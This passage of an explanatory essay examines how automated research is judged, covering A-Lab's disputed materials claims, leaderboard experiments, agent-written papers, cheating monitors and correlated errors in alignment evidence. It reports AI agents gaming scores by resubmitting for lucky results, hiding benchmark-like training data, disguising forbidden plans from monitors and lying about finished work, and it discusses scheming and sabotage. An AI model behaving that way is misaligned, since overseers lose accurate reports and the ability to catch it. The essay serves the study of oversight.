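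The trial on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 lacked this protection because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself. The 65% is again the best of many results.

The researchers openly state that they chose failures that are widely studied and that public benchmarks can measure, and the paper's title includes the word "well-characterized". Ten failures are a broader sample than one weak-to-strong task, but all ten met the same two criteria.

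### When a leaderboard replaces the research

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three experiments it had run with automated alignment research. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and submitted findings, usually a couple of hundred in total. Each submission was scored on a hidden test and ranked on a shared leaderboard. To find out what the agents were really trying to do, the researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through, questioned the copy and had another model rate the answers.

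The first task was to teach a model made-up groups of concepts without making it incoherent. The check-ins showed that some agents had lost focus, although scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had stayed on task. One agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public test and was working directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted near-copies of one method more than ten times in a row. The team did not think this had spoiled the overall result.

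It did ruin the third task, in which the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post and a language model scored the text. The agents soon worked out that the scores were noisy, and they all ended up resubmitting the same post in the hope of a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. Telling them to do good science instead had little effect, because their original instructions were to maximise the score. The team repeated the experiment with a different Claude model and saw much the same behaviour. One agent returned to gathering data after a restart cleared its memory, but went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

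The second run was the most successful. The agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost at once, which made the score useless for measuring further progress, so they devised harder tests and found a method that passed them. A repeat with one fewer agent went roughly the same way. The team thinks the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could not raise the score any further. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

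The team acknowledges that the check-ins are also weak evidence, because an agent can lie when questioned. One outside commenter added that asking an agent whether it would behave differently without competition may change what it says. The commenter thought the record of submissions was a better guide than the agents' answers.

Another commenter described a hobby project in which Claude had to write a program that redraws images as polygons. Claude was told that the result would depend on a hidden set of images and that the visible score was only a stand-in. It used the last 13 of its 20 submissions to try different random seeds on the same algorithm. This is one person's account of one run, but it suggests that a final test still needs to be run even when the agent has been told about it.

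## Results judged by those who produced them

The team or system that produced a result often also runs that final test and decides whether the result has passed. Self-grading means having a result judged by the system that produced it, by that system's developer or by a closely related model. Careful researchers always check their own work first, so self-grading is not dishonest. But if nobody else checks, the mistakes that affected the result are likely to affect the grade too.

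### How far the grader is from the result

Graders can be ordered by their distance from the result, starting with the closest.

1. The system itself. It has every detail of the work to hand, but a false assumption that spoiled the work will probably spoil the check as well.

2. A copy or close relative of the system. A fresh copy has not spent two days on the idea, so it may catch slips. But it learned from much the same data and may accept the same bad arguments.

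3. The developer's staff. They may know things the system does not, but they also know which answer their employer hopes for. They can be tempted to explain away a bad result, or to adjust the standard after seeing it.

4. An outsider whom the developer pays or invites. This grader has a separate reputation to protect, but sees only what the developer provides and may want to be invited again.

5. An independent critic. Critics can publish whatever they find, but they usually have the least information and may not have the time or expertise to use it. They can also have interests of their own, such as a rival method.

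A grader more distant from the producer is less likely to share the producer's mistakes and hopes, but is not necessarily competent, and a stranger who skims a paper may judge it less accurately than its author would.

### A laboratory that identified its own products

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, makes inorganic powders with little human help. In 2023, its targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Models trained on published papers proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. An X-ray instrument then recorded each product's diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged, and software used the pattern to identify the compounds in the powder. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the lab counted a success. Otherwise, it could try another recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An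 autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Human help with two more brought the total to 43.

The software's last step was Rietveld refinement, in which an analyst proposes which crystals are present, calculates the pattern they would produce, and adjusts details such as the atomic spacing until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match does not prove the proposal right, because different crystals can have nearly identical patterns. According to the supplement to their paper, Szymanski and colleagues trained a program to make the adjustments by rewarding it for reducing the mismatch in few steps, regardless of whether the proposed crystals were the right ones. They trained it on eight patterns from a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

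Chemists at Princeton and University College London then went through all 43 products. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of them was a new material. A-Lab's makers had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and seven as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36:

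| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common error involved disorder in crystals. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own fixed positions, while in a disordered one, two metals share the same positions at random. The calculations behind A-Lab's targets assumed order, but in many cases chemists already knew a disordered version of the compound.

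Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, is a good example. If the two metals had been ordered as predicted, the pattern would have had an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and it did not. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the width of the crystal's repeating unit changes steadily with the mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The value for A-Lab's product was 4.203, so the share of nickel in an ordinary mixture would be

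(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The recipe contained three parts magnesium to one part nickel, so nickel should make up a quarter of the metal in a simple mixture. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made a mixture that chemists had studied for years. Five other products belonged to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues blame much of this on looking only for confirmation. A chemist who wants to show that a powder contains a new compound should first try to explain its pattern with known compounds, including unreacted ingredients. The researchers shared responsibility with the software. When the predicted structure fitted badly and they suspected disorder, they substituted a disordered version, as they said in their paper. This changed the prediction to suit the measurement, and the substitute was usually an already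 known compound.

### What the A-Lab team corrected

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work, defended it in December 2023 after Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, posted an early analysis online. Chemistry World reports that Ceder provided additional data, which he argued confirmed that A-Lab had made the compounds. The team replied formally in a 2026 *Author Correction*, writing that it had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". It had also refined all the patterns again by hand, and outside reviewers had checked this work.

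| | Targets | Made by A-Lab alone | With human help | Claim of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 | 41 | 43 | New materials |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | No recount | No recount | None new |
| Corrected paper, 2026 | 57 | 36, with 4 more inconclusive | 38 | New to the platform |

The team dropped one target because it had been in the training data by mistake, so that compound was not new even to the platform. The 36 successes in the corrected paper are also not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. Their set included the two made with human help and excluded the partial successes.

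The corrected figures and the critics' verdict conflict less than they seem to. The article, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so a known disordered compound can be a success. That is a reasonable standard for a machine whose job is to make a requested powder, and the team's recount is probably the better evidence of whether A-Lab met it, because the team worked from the original measurements. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the patterns from published images and do not claim their fits are definitive. But part of the disagreement is about what A-Lab made, because they think some of the products were mixtures of other known compounds.

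The critics were right about novelty. The team's explanation that readers had misinterpreted the claim is hard to accept, since the original title included the words "novel materials" and the team had chosen targets that were missing from the standard database of known crystals. A copy of the corrected article still has a summary stating that A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds". The underlying problem also persists. Juelsholt (2025) says in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that newer prediction tools still often misclassify known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

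Leeman and colleagues praised the robotics and the choice of recipes, and their criticism doesn't suggest that A-Lab was bad at making powders. It was much worse at identifying what it had made, but its developers at first trusted it to do both.

### Agents' papers marked by experts on the question

A-Lab's critics had physical samples to argue about, but a research paper on an open question has no comparable physical evidence, so the choice of grader matters more. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The test allows several graders of the same work to be compared. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how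 to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the model and credits for graphics processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. They gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

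The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-made datasets, gave up on the ambitious hypotheses within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who marked the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agents hadn't faked anything, and they withdrew their original, more marketable claims when the experiments failed. One small result about misaligned personas interested the people who marked it.

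Each research agent could also send its paper to a second agent that saw only the finished document and a review form. Kirgis and colleagues call this self-review, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human experts raised later, but it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better experiments. An external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both research agents gave its recommendations too much weight in their final reports.

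So the closer grader was stricter than the more distant one, and it was right. This is only mildly encouraging for automated review, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

### What an accepted paper shows

Developers of "AI scientist" systems have usually relied on other graders. The 2024 AI Scientist came with a simulated peer review. In 2025, its developers submitted three papers written by its successor, AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, an AI conference. The reviewers did not know which papers a machine had written, and one of the three scored above the threshold for acceptance. The developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted at the main ACL conference on language processing, although people had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

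These reviewers were independent, which is an advantage over a simulated review. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that conference reviewers often have little time and may not be experts on the question. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

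A developer benefits more from this noise if it submits several papers. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one of three gets in is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. One acceptance in three is therefore modest evidence, and an acceptance is weaker evidence still if the developer does not say how many papers it submitted.

The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell whether an agent had made progress. But they weren't neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches, and were co-authors of the study. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts could disagree with them, and they repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed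 in similar ways. They plan to test newer models. For now the study is good evidence that these agents could not do this kind of research in mid-2026, and it also shows how much expert labour this kind of evaluation takes.

### One model as researcher and inspector

Expert labour of that kind was impractical for the experiment on ten alignment failures, in which agents produced 1,601 methods, so Chen and colleagues gave most of the inspection to AI models. Before an agent could train a model, another instance of Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, checked that the agent's code did not use benchmark data, copy a stronger model's answers or use a larger model to generate data. A second monitor compared the code with the agent's write-up. After each run, a third monitor scanned the full records, including the agents' written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed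 each flagged record to decide whether the agent had cheated.

The same model thus did the research, inspected the code and made the final judgment on suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, it resubmitted a model in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to hide the resemblance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Some cases involved more than one of these.

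The 2.4% is the rate of cheating that the monitors caught. Leaving aside false accusations, it depends on three quantities:

detected rate = true rate × share that the scan flags × share of those that the reviewer confirms

Suppose the scan flags 60% of the cheating and the reviewer confirms 80% of that. The monitors count 48% of all cheating, and the true rate is about 5%. If the scan flags 20% and the reviewer confirms 50% of that, the monitors count 10% of all cheating, and the true rate is about 24%. The second review protects honest agents from false accusations, but it cannot recover cheating the scan missed, because it covers only the flagged records.

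The monitors may have missed some cases. Several of the agents they caught had openly written down their intentions. One, for example, explained how it would word its description to emphasise that its rules were generic. An agent that cheated without writing this down would be harder to catch, and a reviewer running on the same model might accept the same excuse. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs. Methods that exploit a flaw in a way nobody has thought to forbid would not count as cheating.

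The main results do not depend on the monitors alone. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data, and training data that only imitated a benchmark's format should have helped little in the Petri audits. Those audits were not fully independent either, because the judge was a model related to the AI researcher. Still, undetected cheating is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The evidence that the methods work is considerably stronger than the evidence that agents cheat only 2.4% of the time.

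### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Developers also assess how dangerous their own models are. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

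Anthropic's models had become too good for most of its tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 1%, although a company would want to treat those results very differently.

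Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

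METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But the procedure could correct only mistakes that overrated the model. If any of the other eleven had misread the question and underrated it, nobody would have found out. The survey's wording may also have lowered the ratings, because the heading of the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

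METR also questioned the argument itself, because a model that cannot replace a researcher might still do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. That could speed up AI progress enormously, along with the risks Anthropic was trying to rule out.

METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of such work, and because people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a whole field. Anthropic was probably right, but it had claimed more than its survey could support. For a model near the threshold, a survey like this could have led to the same reassuring conclusion even if it were false.

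METR was not fully independent. It had signed a confidentiality agreement and relied partly on material from Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants to limit future vetoes to removing sensitive information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further by making its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of reviewing a company's own case.

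### Why developers still grade much of their own work

The simplest defence of self-grading is that developers know their systems best. The A-Lab team had the original measurements, while its critics were tracing curves from pictures. METR found that Anthropic's unpublished information added meaningful evidence that the risk was low. METR also acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to assess whether AI research would be automated before dangerous automation arrived in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

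Expert outsiders are also scarce. Marking an agent's paper takes days from somebody who knows the exact question, which is why Kirgis and colleagues marked only two. If outsiders had to check each of 1,601 methods that carefully, the agents would save very little human time. Some checking by AI models or the developer's staff is unavoidable, and it can be useful. The code monitor, for example, can discourage or remove many cheats even if it misses some.

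These teams did not want only to look good, since they also published much of the evidence against themselves. The A-Lab paper analysed the targets the lab failed to make and included the diffraction patterns that its critics later used. Chen and colleagues published their agents' incriminating reasoning. Anthropic disclosed in the documentation for Opus 4.6 that five employees had first answered differently.

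Such openness is a strong reason to trust the teams' good faith but a weaker reason to trust their conclusions, since the A-Lab team published patterns that contradicted its claims without recognising the contradiction. Chemists from outside the team recognised it, and the correction came more than two years after the original paper. An AI company may decide within weeks whether to release a model, so an outside check is of little use to that decision unless someone arranges it early. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review for the next risk report, in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that it had not done so.

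## Alignment research that no score can judge

The chemists who disputed A-Lab's claims could check them against X-ray patterns, but reviewers of alignment research often have no comparable evidence. A benchmark can show that a model lies less often in tests, but not whether it would lie when a lie would do serious harm.

### Ground truth, proxies and fuzzy tasks

Ground truth is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the arrangement of atoms in a crystal or a flaw that testers have deliberately trained into a model. A proxy stands in for the property people care about. Body temperature is a proxy for infection, and doctors know roughly how far to trust it because they can compare it with laboratory tests. Without ground truth, a proxy may still be good, but people have to argue that it is.

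Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though it may still be easy to supervise. For example, nobody can state exactly what makes a shape in a photograph a bus, but almost anyone can check whether a program has labelled one correctly. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an experiment on a small model implies for a large one and deciding which lines of research deserve more money.

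The word "systematically" matters because random mistakes are easier to deal with. A company can reduce random mistakes by averaging the judgments of ten reviewers, but if a well-written report impresses all of them too easily, the average will be about as wrong as one reviewer's judgment.

Many projects mix crisp and fuzzy work. An agent that searches for prompts that make a model misbehave is doing crisp work when it runs code, but it also decides which misbehaviour to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret the model's reply. Agents already make these fuzzy judgements in work that appears crisp, and the judgements affect whether the experiment is valid.

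### What settles a claim in four fields

| Field | What settles a claim | How soon | What an error costs meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof that a computer has checked step by step | Hours or days with a formal proof, months or years of expert review without one | Other mathematicians' time, and any later proofs that rely on the result |
| Materials science | A sample, measurements of it and other laboratories' attempts to make it | Days for a measurement, sometimes years for a dispute, as with A-Lab | Wasted laboratory work |
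| Benchmark-driven machine learning | A score on test data that the method has not used | Hours or days | A failed training run or a disappointing product |
| Alignment of an advanced model | Nothing directly, so people judge how well tests, audits and probes stand in for behaviour that matters | Possibly only after release | A misaligned model in use, which may also help to assess its successor |

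These are generalisations, and alignment isn't the only field where checking is hard. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, attributes the good record of the natural sciences to experiments that keep testing people's ideas and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields that lack these progress more slowly. Neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. The main difference, shown in the last column of the table, is that a mistaken result in alignment can be used to certify the next AI that does the research, which doesn't usually happen with a mistaken theory in economics.

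### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, a machine can check much of what automated research produces. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a machine-checked proof in Lean.

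A reader of those proofs doesn't have to trust the model or the company, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the theorem in the manuscript and judge whether the result is new and important. The check can also be quick. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports the company's figures of about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it.

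For the other 58% of the main results, somebody has to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) had already described the correctness of such proofs as "hard to establish without expert review". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually take months or years to accept a major result.

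OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. It also reports that, according to a company representative, about half the results had appeared without full verification. The mistake did little harm, since OpenAI's own audit found it and nobody had built on the results. But even in mathematics, which has nearly ideal ground truth, experts complained that they could not keep up with the volume. Alignment researchers would face the same volume without anything like Lean for the questions that matter most.

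### How errors could go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Their concern is research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents have noticed. They set aside two other ways automated alignment research could fail. Agents might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case the developer would at least know that it had failed.

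The argument starts from the claim that nobody can directly observe whether an advanced model is safe. This is most convincing for scheming, because a scheming model would behave well whenever it expected misbehaviour to be caught. It is less so for sycophancy, which users see in ordinary conversation. Bowkis and colleagues concede that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. The claim is therefore mostly about future models, and nobody knows how soon it will apply.

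If researchers cannot directly observe what they want to measure, they must use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with planted flaws and probes of a model's internal activity. Researchers who try to make models more capable use proxies too, but they can usually also measure the thing they want. If a coding benchmark rewards bad code, its users will notice fairly soon. Better tools for reading a model's internals might one day narrow this gap for alignment researchers. Carlsmith points out that if people could tell what a model was trying to do, they would have strong evidence about its work even where they could not judge the work itself. Current probes provide only hints of what a model is trying to do, so they remain proxies.

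Bowkis and colleagues claim that people are bad at judging how relevant a proxy is. They cite the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory undermined it. The aether shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades. Bowkis and colleagues also report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures are weaker evidence for the claim, because the testers knew that the tasks were impossible and so recognised the false answers. A better example is Chen and colleagues' method for reducing deception, which looked much more effective on the benchmarks than in the Petri audit.

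Trial and error is a much safer way to correct mistakes in alignment research than in the final safety assessment that relies on it. An overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned model before anyone found the error. Physicists abandoned the aether because they could keep experimenting, and a wrong theory of light did no harm in the meantime. Alignment researchers can likewise repeat an experiment on a small model as often as they like, and if an audit misses a planted flaw, they can improve the audit without endangering anyone.

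Companies can also learn from released models as long as those models are too weak to do lasting harm. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine depends on gradual progress, in which each generation of agents helps assess a slightly more capable successor. Smaller steps should make each assessment easier, but they also require more assessments. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one of 20 would be badly wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

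The argument so far also applies to human researchers, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors would be harder to spot in work by AI.

### Why AI authorship could make errors harder to spot

The first is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which tends to remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the ones they overlook. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and further training removes 90% of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers who catch every obvious error but no subtle ones would miss 20 errors out of 100 before the training and 20 out of 28 after it. Because they now find eight errors instead of 80, they may conclude that the work is sound. Bowkis and colleagues think that continued pressure could also make the remaining errors harder to see. Human researchers try to please reviewers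 too, but training shapes an agent's behaviour much more directly.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human work may not think to look for it. But if people and agents make different mistakes, they should catch more by checking each other's work than either group would alone.

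Agents that run on the same model share its training data and tendencies, so they are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. They can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and the links between findings become harder to trace. Both problems would get worse if agents began to invent the measures of success, because a flaw in a measure affects every later study that uses it. People understand the limits of "performance gap recovered", a measure they invented, but they might not understand the limits of one that an agent proposed.

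Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, and a company in a hurry might accept them anyway. This is the most speculative of the five reasons. A company could instead refuse to rely on any argument that its staff did not understand. It would then know that it had no usable solution, rather than trust one with a hidden error.

The paper doesn't estimate how much harder these effects would make it to spot errors. It proposes an experiment that could help provide an estimate, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, also using agents, tries to find them. Without such results, the five reasons justify caution, but they don't show that AI research contains more undetected errors than human research.

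### When ten studies count as two

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every finding in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by AI agents, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But all ten may rely on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail together, even if each reported its experiment accurately.

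A standard formula from statistics shows how large the effect can be. If n studies are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then the average of all n is as precise as the average of this many independent studies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten studies with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The correlations here are illustrative, and Bowkis and colleagues do not give a figure.

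| Correlation between any two studies | Weight of 10 studies | Weight of 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, another 990 studies add about a fifth as much evidence as one independent study. Cheap agents can therefore produce a lot of research without making an assessment much more certain.

The effect on a decision can be large. Suppose an executive starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and each independent study doubles the odds that it is not. Ten independent studies would raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If the ten together carry the weight of only 1.8 independent studies, the odds would be about 3.5 to 1 and the chance of scheming about 22%. Someone who wrongly treated the ten as independent would report a 0.1% chance instead of 22%.

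The formula requires every pair of studies to be linked equally closely, but in real evidence the links vary. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of findings can depend on one another even if every pair is independent. If two coins are tossed, for example, knowing one of three facts (how the first landed, how the second landed, whether they match) doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. Links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008 by pricing bundles of mortgages using data from years of rising house prices. When prices fell, loans that had seemed largely independent failed together.

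The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was a small example of the same problem: one mistake invalidated three papers. Mathematicians could trace which results it affected because a proof must include the earlier results it relies on. Alignment papers may share an unstated assumption, and an error in it would be harder to trace.

A company could try to avoid the problem by basing its assessment on a few important studies, but if an agent chooses them, the company must trust the agent's judgement instead. Replacing the agents with people would reduce the correlation without removing it, because human researchers also share methods and biases.

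### Whether checking is easier than producing

The most common reply to these worries is that people can check work they could not have produced. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) makes this a main part of the case for OpenAI's plan. Leike observes that football fans can tell who is winning and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. If evaluation is easier than generation, people can leave most of the research to agents and spend their own time checking it.

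Leike's closest comparison is with peer review. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews together take about 12 hours, roughly a hundredth as long. Yet the two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of their decisions. That is better than chance, but not by a wide margin, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²).

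Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two committees with the same bias will agree and both be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about shared bias. Leike wrote that his examples do not imply that the principle that checking work is easier than doing it holds for alignment research, and he listed cases where it fails. Most buyers cannot tell whether a nutritional supplement works, for instance, so the market is full of bad ones. Checking code for a hidden trap without running it may be harder than rewriting it. Work designed to fool a reviewer is harder to check than honest work, and Leike describes how a malicious system could plant a flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training.

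The weak-to-strong experiment supports the reply more directly, because Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to propose them. But they could already tell from a score which ideas were worth reading. They also did not have to decide, for each idea, whether the set-up was a good model of people supervising a smarter system, because they had dealt with that fuzzy question when they chose the task. Their experience is good evidence that checking takes relatively little time once people have agreed on a proxy.

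Leike also replies that human alignment research has the same weakness. If checking such research were no easier than producing it, a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a strong argument against simply leaving the work to people. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, so they disagree with Leike about whether AI authorship makes the problem much worse.

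A commenter on their paper expects people to discount all AI-produced research because they will know that much of it is unreliable. Millions of AI papers may then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This seems likely among careful researchers, but less likely at a company that has to decide on a release within weeks and wants to go ahead.

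### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith explains why a report may deserve less trust when it comes from an agent than when the same report comes from a colleague. People judge work partly by examining it and partly by what they know about how it was produced. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because few suspects could invent one, but a superintelligence easily could, so its alibi would prove little. Researchers usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they may lack comparable evidence about an agent.

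He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data and predicts new results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue. People have a good record of judging normal science and a much worse record with conceptual research.

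Much alignment research belongs to the first two kinds. Reducing a model's rate of sycophancy means improving a number, and finding out why an audit misses planted flaws is ordinary experimental science. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating experiments. He also thinks automated experiments could help with the rest, because agents could use questions with known answers to test ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers who can mark physics problems at the two easiest levels, but not the third, could train a model on the easiest and test it on the second. Its performance there would give them some evidence about how far to trust it on the third.

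Another approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate AI. People might split a hard question into easier parts, or listen to two models argue opposite sides. Carlsmith doubts that this could let a team of ordinary crowd workers judge new work in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the parts will still require difficult judgements, and that existing methods don't correctly combine answers whose uncertainties are linked. But Carlsmith's goal is more modest than theirs. He wants people to be able to check agents about as good as the best human researchers, and he leaves the harder problem of superintelligence until such agents can help with it.

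The two analyses agree on the most dangerous step, which is making the safety case for an automated researcher. Carlsmith acknowledges that even this is partly conceptual, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without much new conceptual research by AI. He also finds it reassuring that companies face similar evaluation problems in medicine and product design, and so have commercial reasons to solve them. But those commercial solutions may come too late, and a mistaken safety case may be impossible to undo, unlike a failed training run, which a company can repeat.

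An AI doing alignment research might have a stake in how its work is judged, whereas Lenat's program AM had nothing to gain from his approval. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If a later model were scheming, reviewers would have to catch deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes, and notice when the model was holding back its best ideas.

### Automation collapse

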